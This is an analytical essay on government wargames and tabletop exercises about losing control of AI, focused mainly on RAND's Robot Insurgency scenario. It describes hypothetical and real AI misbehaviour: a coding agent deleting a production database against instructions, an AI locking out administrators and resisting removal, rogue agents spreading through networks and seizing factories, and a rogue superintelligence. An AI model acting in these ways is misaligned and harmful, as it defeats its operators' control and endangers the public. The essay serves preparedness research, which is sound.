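# What defense wargames and exercises show about loss of control over AI

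## How exercises work as evidence about uncontrolled AI

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot reliably predict, limit or stop. It differs from misuse, in which people use an AI system for harmful ends and the system does roughly what they want. Officials and analysts often use the term "rogue AI" for a system that acts against its operators' wishes without human direction; the term does not imply malice. Since 2025, officials, military officers and researchers have rehearsed crises of this kind, often in short tabletop exercises, and think tanks have published what the players said. How much readers can learn from those accounts depends on how the organizers defined "loss of control" and how they then built the exercises.

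### Three degrees of lost control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this includes a model that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment by experts from many countries, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes an episode that an engineer can end in an afternoon.

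Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees, based on severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A *deviation* does some harm and is easy to stop, as when a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They put CyberChain Reaction, a published scenario, in this category. In it, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people finally take the machines offline while the AI resists removal. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The trigger can be misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended,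 or a simple malfunction. They argue that malfunctions would remain a risk even if the alignment problem were solved.

The Apollo team draws the line between a deviation and the bounded degree at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and considers anything below it to fall short of loss of control proper. The figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. The team's evidence is a review of 130 works, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Eight of the 12 fell in the bounded degree, four were extinctions, and none fell below the line.

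People who write scenarios about future AI tend to pick large disasters, so a shortage of small ones in the literature is weak evidence about what the term should cover. The team also used a single dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends in an hour from a milder one that lasts for years. The labels are still useful. A crisis exercise for senior officials almost has to rehearse the bounded degree, because a deleted database is too minor to need their attention and nobody would be left to respond to extinction.

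### Wargames, tabletop exercises and paper studies

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict or crisis in which players' decisions change what happens next. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes the players as the protagonists, whose main challenge usually comes from opponents who think and adapt.

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles, hear about a scripted crisis and discuss how they would respond. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic form, where the facts stay fixed, from an advanced one, where prewritten messages change the situation during the discussion. Tabletops and wargames overlap, since FEMA allows players' decisions to affect an advanced tabletop and allows a game's consequences to be written in advance. For interpreting the results, the important difference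 is whether players face the consequences of a bad decision. In a wargame an opponent or umpire imposes them, but in a tabletop the next message may be the same whatever the players chose.

A paper study has no players. Researchers draw conclusions from literature, law and technical facts, as the Apollo team did. They can cover far more than a dozen people can in two hours, and they can show their calculations. But nobody has to settle on a recommendation with colleagues who disagree.

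### The Day After method

Most of the documented exercises on AI crises at RAND, an American nonprofit research organization with a long history in defense, follow the Day After method, which began with exercises on nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force that drew more than 200 people from government, the military, the press and policy research. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president. They started on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, moved to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon, and ended on "the day before", months or years earlier, when a different policy might have prevented or softened the crisis. After each step, they wrote a memo to the president. RAND later applied the method to computer security. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes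 an exercise about attacks on information systems during a regional crisis.

The 1993 team considered and rejected four other approaches. A literature review would have captured only the views of people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire called for a random sample that the team had no way to draw, and results in percentages might have suggested more precision than the team could claim. Two-sided gaming, with one group playing the new nuclear power, would have challenged players' ideas, but each game might have developed differently, which would have made it impossible to compare the groups' strategies. A fixed storyline allows that comparison because every group faces the same facts, but the groups' choices then do little to change those facts.

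*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which RAND adapted for crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though its definition is disputed. Organizers begin with a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies otherwise, players assume politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today. The organizers then recruit ten to sixteen players for their careers and knowledge. Players don't have to prepare, and the exercise takes two hours.

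In Robot Insurgency, RAND's scenario about uncontrolled AI, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the US president on security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The role-play was light, so a player could represent the Treasury's interests, for instance, without having to imitate any past or present Treasury secretary.

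The exercise has two turns, and in each one players receive new facts and then decide. In turn one, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, the courses of action proposed by the players' fictional staffs, and where each might lead, and the group works toward a recommendation for the president. In turn two, the expert reports new developments, which are usually worse but sometimes only unexpected, and the group repeats the discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their first answers. Some runs add backcasting, a discussion of what someone could have done beforehand, which ended every exercise in 1993 but is optional in the AI series.

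Notetakers record the pivotal issues in the discussion, the capabilities players wish they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they would want prepared in advance, including items that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare notes across several runs of one scenario and write an after-action report, which describes what players said and did and what the organizers conclude from it. This method tilts the findings toward missing capabilities, because notetakers listen for them and have no equally prominent place to record a player's view that existing powers would be enough.

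By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these exercises, each on one of nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of its AGI team. At two hours a run, that is about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per run. RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. There is much less evidence on any one scenario. Smith and colleagues had four runs of Robot Insurgency, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report in the same series, draws on six runs of Two Moonshots.

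### What players' discussions can establish

Girven says the series aims for preparedness, not prediction. This fits the distinction Goldblum and Reddie (2023) draw between exploratory and analytical games in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*. An exploratory game brings knowledgeable people together over a problem to find out what information they need before they can decide and which resources matter. An analytical game collects data to answer a specific question, such as whether a new weapon makes war more likely. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often run exploratory games and report them as if they were analytical. The Day After exercises are exploratory, and as such they can produce three useful kinds of result.

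Exercises show which open questions make it hard for players to decide what to do. In Two Moonshots, players' advice on how to respond to a Chinese crash program for AGI depended on whether they believed the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. A government that expects to face that decision could commission work now on whether the advantage would last.

Exercises also show which powers players want but believe they lack, such as a way to switch off selected machines across the country. Former officials are often right that a power is missing, but a lawyer or an engineer should check.

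The most reliable findings from exercises are conflicts between options. If one response to a cyberattack requires mobilizing against China and another requires China's urgent help, a president cannot fully pursue both. Readers can verify this conflict by reasoning, so it would hold even if only one group in fifty had noticed it.

In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend wargames for rare events and for topics where evidence is hard to observe. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, advises scholars against using wargames when real-world data is available. By that standard, bounded loss of control was a suitable topic for wargames in 2025, when Stix and colleagues knew of no real event on that scale.

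### Where the evidence runs out

An exercise cannot show how likely its crisis is, because the organizers decide that the crisis happens. The Ministry of Defence's general rule is that a wargame can illustrate that something is plausible, but not that it is probable. Fifty-two runs do not change this, since every run starts from a disaster that RAND chose.

Exercises also cannot show what real leaders would do. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue in favor of wargames that they immerse their players, confront them with the consequences of their decisions and often use people who resemble actual decision-makers more closely than survey respondents do. Tecott replies that when the stakes in the story are destroyed cities and millions of deaths, it takes a leap to conclude that players would think and behave as policymakers would under such stress. This objection is stronger for Day After exercises,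 because two hours of light role-play provides little immersion and the consequences arrive on schedule whatever the players decide.

Games also push people to act, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists a strong bias toward action among the method's standing problems. Players in a Day After exercise have come to discuss courses of action, so waiting for more information is an unappealing way to use a turn.

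The sample is also small. Thirteen people in one room hear and influence one another, so for most purposes a run is one observation, not thirteen. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible groups would raise a certain point. The chance that four groups in a row raise it is $p^4$, which is still about 5 percent when $p$ is 0.47. So by the usual statistical standard, a point raised in all four exercises could be one that slightly fewer than half of all groups would raise. If six groups in a row raised it, the share could still be as low as about 61 percent. This calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes random groups and an unchanging scenario. RAND picked its players by career and recommendation, and Smith and colleagues note that they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Millot and colleagues acknowledged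 the same limit in 1993, when they disclaimed any statistical relevance for their findings. They did believe they had found the main schools of thought in Washington, which is a more modest claim and a fair one for the method.

The exercises most lack a control, meaning a second set of groups that play the same crisis with one fact changed, and more runs would not supply it. Goldblum and Reddie point out that without a control, nobody can tell whether an outcome came from the thing under study or from something else in the design. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes what a controlled wargame requires. In SIGNAL, a board and online game about three fictional countries, some players get special nuclear weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, and others do not. The designers assign players to conditions at random, keep the rules fixed,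 and have collected hundreds of games from thousands of players. Using SIGNAL, Goldblum, Reddie and their collaborators found some support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely.

SIGNAL uses an abstract world to get clean comparisons, and it gives up the exchanges with professional policymakers that a seminar-style game offers. This drawback bears directly on AI crises. In RAND's format, for example, a former deputy secretary could explain why two agencies would never share a network, which SIGNAL could not capture.

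A Day After exercise has no opposing player, so in the runs about rogue AI, nobody plays the AI, and it does only what the scenario specifies. If the players decide to isolate a data center, nobody tries to get around them. The after-action report can therefore record that they wanted to isolate it, but not whether that would have worked.

### A finding that the script produces

A game's designers influence its outcome even when they have no particular result in mind. League and Dawson ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI models as the players. The two sides avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, where one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side also had an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say that these runs cannot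 settle what causes escalation. But a report on the third version alone could easily have given the impression that AI models are prone to nuclear war.

In larger wargames, designers exert much of this influence through the umpires. Goldblum and Reddie worry about organizers who steer outcomes between rounds, and Tecott writes that adjudicators sometimes push a game in the direction they want without acknowledging it. The Day After method leaves little to umpire, so the designers' influence comes mainly through the script, where a careful reader can at least see it.

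Robot Insurgency is a clear example. In turn one, the players learn of a massive cyberattack on the United States but not who carried it out. The organizers ask them to make several decisions, including how to respond while the attacker's identity is uncertain. The players spend much of the turn on attribution (establishing who or what caused an attack), and the notetaker records it as a key issue. Smith and colleagues then list the need for proper attribution as the first of their main takeaways and say it "emerged" from the exercises, although the scenario had already raised the question.

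Attribution came up in all four runs, but this is very weak evidence that it would be the central difficulty in a real loss-of-control crisis. Players receive an anonymous attack and a question about who was behind it, so they were almost certain to focus on attribution. Turn two provides no evidence about how hard attribution would be, because players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible after one week of game time, without having to work it out.

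Part of the finding still holds because, although the script made the players ask who was responsible, they supplied their own reasons why the answer mattered. They reasoned that the right response would differ for China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and that some of those responses would rule out others. They also looked for no-regret actions, which are worth taking whoever or whatever turns out to be responsible. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might give players the means to analyze and attribute the attack quickly. If RAND kept everything else the same, comparing those runs with the original ones would come close to the controlled test that Goldblum and Reddie ask for, and could show how much of the players' trouble came from not knowing who or what the attacker was.

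## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency is the most fully documented exercise in which people playing US leaders face a rogue AI. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time, and Smith and colleagues published the after-action report that October. They designed the scenario to represent both a large cyberattack by a state using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and an attack by agents that nobody is directing. The team thought one scenario could serve for both because an uncontrolled AI would also have to act through computer networks, at least at first. They leaned toward the uncontrolled case because the harm could be very large, although nobody knows what form it would take.

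### An attack, and a week later a culprit

The scenario is set in late 2025 and early 2026. In turn one, the committee meets after a massive cyberattack on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines that act on the physical world. The targets include autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

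Nobody has established who is responsible. The government is considering military action against the suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents and the economic fallout. The players have to advise the president on how to act while the attacker's identity is uncertain, how to respond to the attack, and how to prevent another.

In turn two, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to act on their own, for instance by taking over factories. They are undermining economies, armed forces and society. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

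On the Apollo team's scale, turn one is a bounded loss of control, because the damage is severe but people could still plausibly contain it. Turn two comes close to a strict loss of control. Many players thought the agents had spread so far by then that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

### Who the players were

Smith and colleagues list the players by run and by background. They use "principals" to mean people who hold or have held senior government posts. The analysts came from RAND and other research organizations.

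| Run | Principals, current or former | Government staff, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Current or former officials held 17 of the 50 seats, including all 11 in the fourth run. They held 6 of the 39 seats in the other three runs. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts among its twelve players. The exercise is therefore mostly evidence of how policy analysts reason when they play officials, and only the fourth run is evidence of how officials reason. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions that each seated 15 to 20 senior officials, about as many as all four runs of Robot Insurgency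 combined.

The officials who took part were well qualified. They included former deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations, and the former officials generally had at least five years' experience making senior decisions. In two of the runs, principals played roles they knew first-hand. Most of the current officials were civil servants, and several came from the military, but Smith and colleagues do not say how many of the 17 were still in office.

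Smith and colleagues also pool the notes from all four runs, so a reader cannot compare the officials' session with the one full of junior analysts to see whether experience in government changes the advice. For some points, they do report the number of runs in which the point came up. A point that came up in all four must have come up in the officials' session, but one from only one or two runs might have come entirely from analysts.

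RAND first recruited people whose current or most recent office had worked significantly on AI policy. It then added people from agencies with national security responsibilities, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers interested in AI. These players were probably readier than an average cabinet to believe that an AI could act alone. Smith and colleagues list players from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community, but do not mention Homeland Security. When players needed to know which infrastructure to protect, they fell back on that department's list of critical sectors and found it too general. Officials whom RAND had not invited may have had some of the information the players lacked.

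### Three suspects and two incompatible responses

Attribution made the clearest difference to how players would treat China.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
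| A rogue AI | Lock down networks fast, before the AI spreads | Partner whose help is urgent |

If China was behind the attack, players wanted to mobilize quickly so that it could not exploit the confusion. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China to help close off networks, because the agents could otherwise keep spreading through systems that the United States does not control. Smith and colleagues describe these options as mutually exclusive. It is hard to ask China for help while moving forces to preempt it. China would have good reason to suspect a trick, and a lockdown would require each side to reveal where its networks were weak.

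The terrorist and rogue AI cases both call for China's cooperation, so at this stage it is more urgent for the committee to learn whether China carried out the attack than to fully identify the attacker.

A simple model shows what the committee has to weigh. Let $p$ be the probability that China launched the attack. Let $m$ be the harm from mobilizing against China when it is innocent, and $c$ the harm from cooperating with China when it is guilty. Mobilizing has the lower expected harm only if $(1-p)m < pc$, or

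$$p > \frac{m}{m+c}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the committee should mobilize once China's guilt is more likely than not. If wrongly mobilizing is four times as bad, because it could start a war between nuclear powers while the agents keep spreading, the committee should be more than 80 percent sure. Two advisers who agree on the intelligence can therefore still disagree about what to do if they weigh the two mistakes differently. Better attribution improves the estimate of $p$ but not of the two harms, $m$ and $c$, and Smith and colleagues don't report that the players tried to estimate either harm.

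The model leaves out intermediate options. A president can, for example, raise defensive readiness and telephone Beijing on the same day. The two responses conflict most when the mobilization is preemptive and the cooperation is deep, and Smith and colleagues say only that combining them would be "very difficult". But players in all four runs also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about such attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones. That fear would make the intermediate options less attractive when the committee knew least about the attacker.

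Even a president who knew for certain that a rogue AI was responsible would have to seek China's help while discouraging it from moving on Taiwan. Players strongly feared that China or other states would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for flexible ways to deter those states. That fear makes sense even if China had nothing to do with the attack.

Attributing the attack to a rogue AI also leaves open who built the agents and whether someone released them, by accident or on purpose. Players wanted ways to trace the agents to an origin or owner and to establish whether the attack was intentional. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, China would be partly responsible for the disaster, but its help would still be needed to end it. That case fits neither the first row of the table nor the last.

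### Actions that do not depend on the attacker

The no-regret actions players proposed were to strengthen cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and for military assets such as command and communications, isolate data centers the attackers might have compromised, and draw up plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

This is probably the most practical result of turn one. A committee that can reduce the damage without naming an attacker gains time, which matters most when it is tempted to mobilize against the wrong country. Preparing these measures in advance would be useful whoever the attacker turned out to be, so the case for them is stronger than for any plan that assumes a rogue AI.

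The "no-regret" measures still have drawbacks, however. Disconnecting a data center also disconnects the hospitals or banks that use it. Players knew that their emergency measures could have serious social and economic side effects, but they could not say how large those effects would be and asked for estimates. China could also misread some of the measures. If the Pentagon suddenly hardened its command systems and prepared to disable drones, Beijing might reasonably wonder whether the United States was getting ready to strike. The players' list would be more useful if it included an estimate of each measure's side effects and an assessment of how China would interpret it.

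### What players wanted and thought they lacked

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They were more interested in turning off the riskiest systems than in turning off everything. To do that, the government would need to know which cyber-physical systems are in use in the country and which are vulnerable. It would also need arrangements with the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign because many robots are imported. Players discussed off switches and manual backups, and some argued for physical switches built into the machines, because an attacker who controls the software could make a machine ignore a software command.

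In two runs that included backcasting, players raised serious concerns about security and civil rights. A government that can switch off selected vehicles in an emergency can also switch off a critic's car, and a remote switch on millions of products would be a very valuable target for any attacker, including a rogue AI. A physical switch avoids part of the security problem, but someone has to reach each machine to use it.

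Players also asked for rapid analysis of AI models. They wanted to be able to capture and study copies of the agents, to judge how dangerous they were and develop countermeasures. They noted that most AI talent works in the private sector and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. Some suggested creating a capability inside the government, and others suggested a standing arrangement with AI companies. Girven also lists rapid analysis of AI threats among the common themes of Two Moonshots, so the request was not specific to this scenario's cyberattack. This is only modest confirmation, because the same RAND program ran both exercises.

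Players in every run expected that by turn two the agents would have compromised infrastructure so badly that some of it might not recover. They wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. They also recommended responses that would require large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by then, so the government could not rely on ordinary channels for this coordination.

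This may be the best observation in the exercise, though three of the four groups apparently missed it. Targeted shutdowns depend on contact with manufacturers, and cooperation with China depends on contact with Beijing. If the agents can block, imitate or alter messages, both plans fail at the first step, and a recipient might even act on a false order.

#### A channel to Beijing

All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat and could coordinate. They also wanted plans for bringing other countries together quickly, since that kind of diplomacy is hard to arrange within days.

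The two governments have since moved in this direction. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about a new dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

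An official alert line covers only part of what the players asked for. They also wanted people who already knew each other and had discussed the problem. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, likewise argue for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Players thought of the channel mainly as a way to coordinate in turn two, when everyone knows an AI is responsible. But it could do more good in turn one, when Washington suspects Beijing and has to decide whether to believe a denial. Regular contact beforehand would matter then, because a line that nobody had used before would be of little help with that decision.

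#### Fighting something with no known aim

In turn two, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. A pulse strong enough to destroy the agents' computers would probably also ruin nearby equipment needed for recovery, and it could destroy the copies that analysts wanted to study. Because the agents were all over the world, many of the targets would also be in other countries.

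Players suggested rules of engagement, which specify when and how armed forces may use force, for threats of this kind. These rules would have to cover an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Players also wanted to better understand the agents' motives and psychology, partly so that they could try to communicate with them. This was sensible, because a threat or an offer works only if the other side has something to lose or gain. In the scenario, however, the agents stayed silent and had no known aims, so players could not gain this understanding. The discussion therefore shows that officials and analysts want to know an AI opponent's aims, as they would a human opponent's, but not whether knowing them would help.

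In all four runs, at least some players thought the country would need AI to defend against attacks by AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during a cyberattack. That would be hard to reconcile with the proposal to isolate suspect data centers, because someone would have to decide which facilities could be trusted to keep building defensive AI. The decision would depend on rapid analysis that players believed the government lacked.

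#### The role of civilians

The clearest disagreement was about the public's role, which two groups discussed at length. In turn one they mostly wanted to prevent panic, and in turn two they considered what people might do to protect themselves. Some players thought the threat was so large that the government might call on civilians for something like civil defense, possibly including destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse and destroy systems the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need effective public messaging whatever role it chose for civilians.

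The opponents of civilian action had the stronger argument for most of the machines in the scenario, because civilians cannot tell an infected delivery robot from a healthy one or know which controller keeps the local water safe. The argument is weaker for a machine that is visibly attacking people. A useful public message would have to distinguish these two situations and reach people through networks that the agents may control.

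#### From wishes to priorities

Smith and colleagues highlight three priorities: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. They leave out the back channel to China, although all four groups wanted one and it bears directly on the central dilemma. They include trusted communications under resilience, even though the specific worry about compromised telecommunications came from one run. They do not explain how they ranked the requests, so the three priorities are best read as the team's judgment, alongside the longer list.

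### What the scenario settled in advance

Players learn who the culprit is in turn two, so only turn one could show whether they would suspect an AI on their own. They did so readily, but this is weak evidence about real officials. The players had joined an exercise about advanced AI, RAND had chosen many of them for their work on the subject, and the turn-one scenario already mentioned shutting down systems to contain AI agents. In a real crisis, people would probably suspect familiar culprits first, and an official who suggested a rogue AI was responsible would have to persuade skeptical colleagues.

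The certainty in turn two also makes the players' task easier. In practice, intelligence agencies often attach a level of confidence to the judgments they give the president, and they sometimes disagree. A guilty state might also blame a runaway AI to escape retaliation. Robot Insurgency shows what players would do after receiving a firm answer, but the decision could be hardest when the evidence is evenly split between an AI and China. RAND could test this by giving every group the same ambiguous turn one, then gradually releasing clues that lead to an AI in some runs and to China in others. The results would show how often groups reached the right conclusion, and how many had already recommended mobilization by then.

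The starting point also limits what the exercise can show about prevention and early containment. When the players first meet, the attack has already killed people and similar attacks are under way around the world. By their second meeting, the agents are everywhere. The exercise has no stage at which a company notices strange behavior in one data center and has to decide whether to call the government, or at which a quick disconnection might end the matter. Backcasting lets players discuss prevention, but only after the fact and without facing the consequences of a false alarm. Many of them say that an effective response might be nearly impossible, which is reasonable for the situation RAND gave them but is very little evidence about an outbreak that someone catches on the first day.

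The players represent the US government. Nobody represents the AI companies, robot manufacturers and network owners that would have to carry out much of what the players recommend. A company might refuse to shut down its products, dispute the evidence or take too long. Nobody plays the Chinese leadership either, so every group can assume that a request for help would get a useful answer. These absences probably make the players' plans look more workable than they would be. The late start makes the crisis look more hopeless, but that doesn't cancel out the first bias because the two affect different questions.

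Smith and colleagues suggest two changes for future runs that could address some of this. RAND could run a version of the scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. It could also give players ready-made playbooks and ask them to find the faults, which would get more out of experienced officials than asking them which plans they wish they had. Neither change would test early containment unless RAND also started the scenario earlier, perhaps on the morning when the agents are still in one company's data center and nobody has died. The committee would then have to decide how much disruption to accept based on a warning that might be wrong.

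## Other AI crisis exercises for officials

At least one exercise has started that early. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a simulation the institute ran in Washington that April. Players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weak points in infrastructure, and learned that China might have achieved AGI. Some played American bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency, and others played foreign powers, including China. The players representing China could therefore refuse a request for help, which could not happen in Robot Insurgency.

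The institute says the teams struggled with questions such as how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. It does not report what any team decided or whether any team blamed an AI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute concludes that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. A single session at a university symposium is weak evidence for this, but its starting point was a good choice, because a government would probably first learn of a real loss of control from a doubtful report.

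In most of the other published exercises, people cause the crisis, either by accident or while acting for a rival state or criminal gang. The cause matters because a government can threaten a state or arrest a criminal, but it may have no comparable way to influence an AI system that nobody directs.

### A rogue superintelligence in Ottawa

About two weeks before the Washington simulation, some 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. Their hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes the discussions of seven possible futures. In one, called "Rogue ASI," an artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) pursues its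 own goals outside human control. The participants explored each future instead of managing a crisis in turns, so the meeting was closer to a seminar than a tabletop exercise.

Participants in the Rogue ASI discussion had several of the same ideas as the players in Robot Insurgency. They considered electromagnetic pulse attacks and citizen defense brigades, and some wanted to find out the AI's motives or negotiate with it. The resemblance is only modest confirmation, since people who follow AI policy read much of the same literature. The Canadians did think further about the pulse weapons, though, and acknowledged that using them worldwide would cause mass starvation and destroy people's means of communication.

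They also ranked prevention, through international agreements, above any plan for responding. That conclusion follows largely from the premise, since a response plan could do little against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

China's role changed with the scenario here too. When participants imagined that China alone controlled a superintelligence, they identified no benefits, and some said it would mean the end of the world. The recommendations for a rogue system included monitoring arrangements that could work between adversaries. One participant's impression afterwards was that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

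### FlowGPT and the European cabinets

Shamir and colleagues report the fullest published findings from exercises with senior officials, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session used the Day After method, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of their country's cabinet.

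In turn one, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In turn two, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards. The new model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it.

#### Was it a crisis?

Players spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a worse version of an everyday problem. Criminals attack computer networks constantly, and the scenario only made the attacks faster and more numerous. If attacks rose by 20 percent a month, for example, they would roughly triple in six months, but no month would look much worse than the one before. Robot Insurgency avoided this debate by opening with 26 deaths and disruption across the country.

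Declaring a crisis was also politically difficult, because the cabinet would have to act against a company it had promoted as a national champion and so admit its own failure. Ministers in that position have a reason to keep discussing definitions. Shamir and colleagues report that players wanted thresholds agreed in advance, so that a set level of harm or risk would trigger a national response without further debate.

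Such thresholds are hard to write. A threshold based on damage is easy to measure, but it takes effect only after the damage has occurred. One based on a model's capabilities could take effect earlier, but the government would need a reliable way to test for them, which the players did not have.

#### The developer's word

The cabinet had to decide whether to restrict FlowGPT. The decision depended on how much the model helped criminals and whether better safeguards would stop them. The government had no trustworthy way to assess either question itself, so it had to rely on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily.

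The developer might well have been telling the truth, but it had a commercial interest in giving a reassuring answer, and the ministers who had funded it had a political interest in believing that answer. Players could not tell an honest assessment from a biased one, so no report could settle the argument, whether it was reassuring or alarming. They asked for independent technical capacity and regular information from developers, and they saw public funding and procurement as leverage to get that information. A state that pays for a model can make disclosure a condition of payment, which is much easier to do before a crisis than during one.

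The open-weight rival then removed most of the government's leverage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block accounts, watch for abuse and add safeguards, and a government can order it to do so, but nobody can do this for copies that criminals run on their own machines. FlowGPT's developer could also now reasonably argue that restricting its model would only send criminals to the competitor. The players' remaining options were mostly defensive, such as protecting critical infrastructure and advising those most at risk. They found specific advice more useful than general warnings or silence. They also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

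The organizers scripted some of these difficulties. They made the state the developer's backer and took away its leverage in turn two. One organizer also tests AI models for a government, so the sessions' close attention to independent testing is unsurprising. The debate over the threshold is better evidence because it came up in all three countries and slowed down players whom the organizers had invited to respond to a crisis.

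The sessions are also relevant to loss of control, although no AI acts on its own in them. An early loss of control might look like a few strange log entries at one company, which the company could describe as a bug. Ministers would again have to decide whether it was a crisis, and would again depend on a developer with reasons to play it down. The FlowGPT sessions are probably a better guide to those first days than Robot Insurgency, where there is obviously a crisis.

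### Rival states

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario opens with a US intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn two, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support. The players therefore had to judge two technical claims rather than respond to an attack.

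In Two Moonshots, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that players often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. Players disagreed about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players in Robot Insurgency split over China in a similar way, but because they were unsure who was behind the attack. In Two Moonshots everyone knew what China was doing, and better intelligence about the attacker would not have settled the disagreement.

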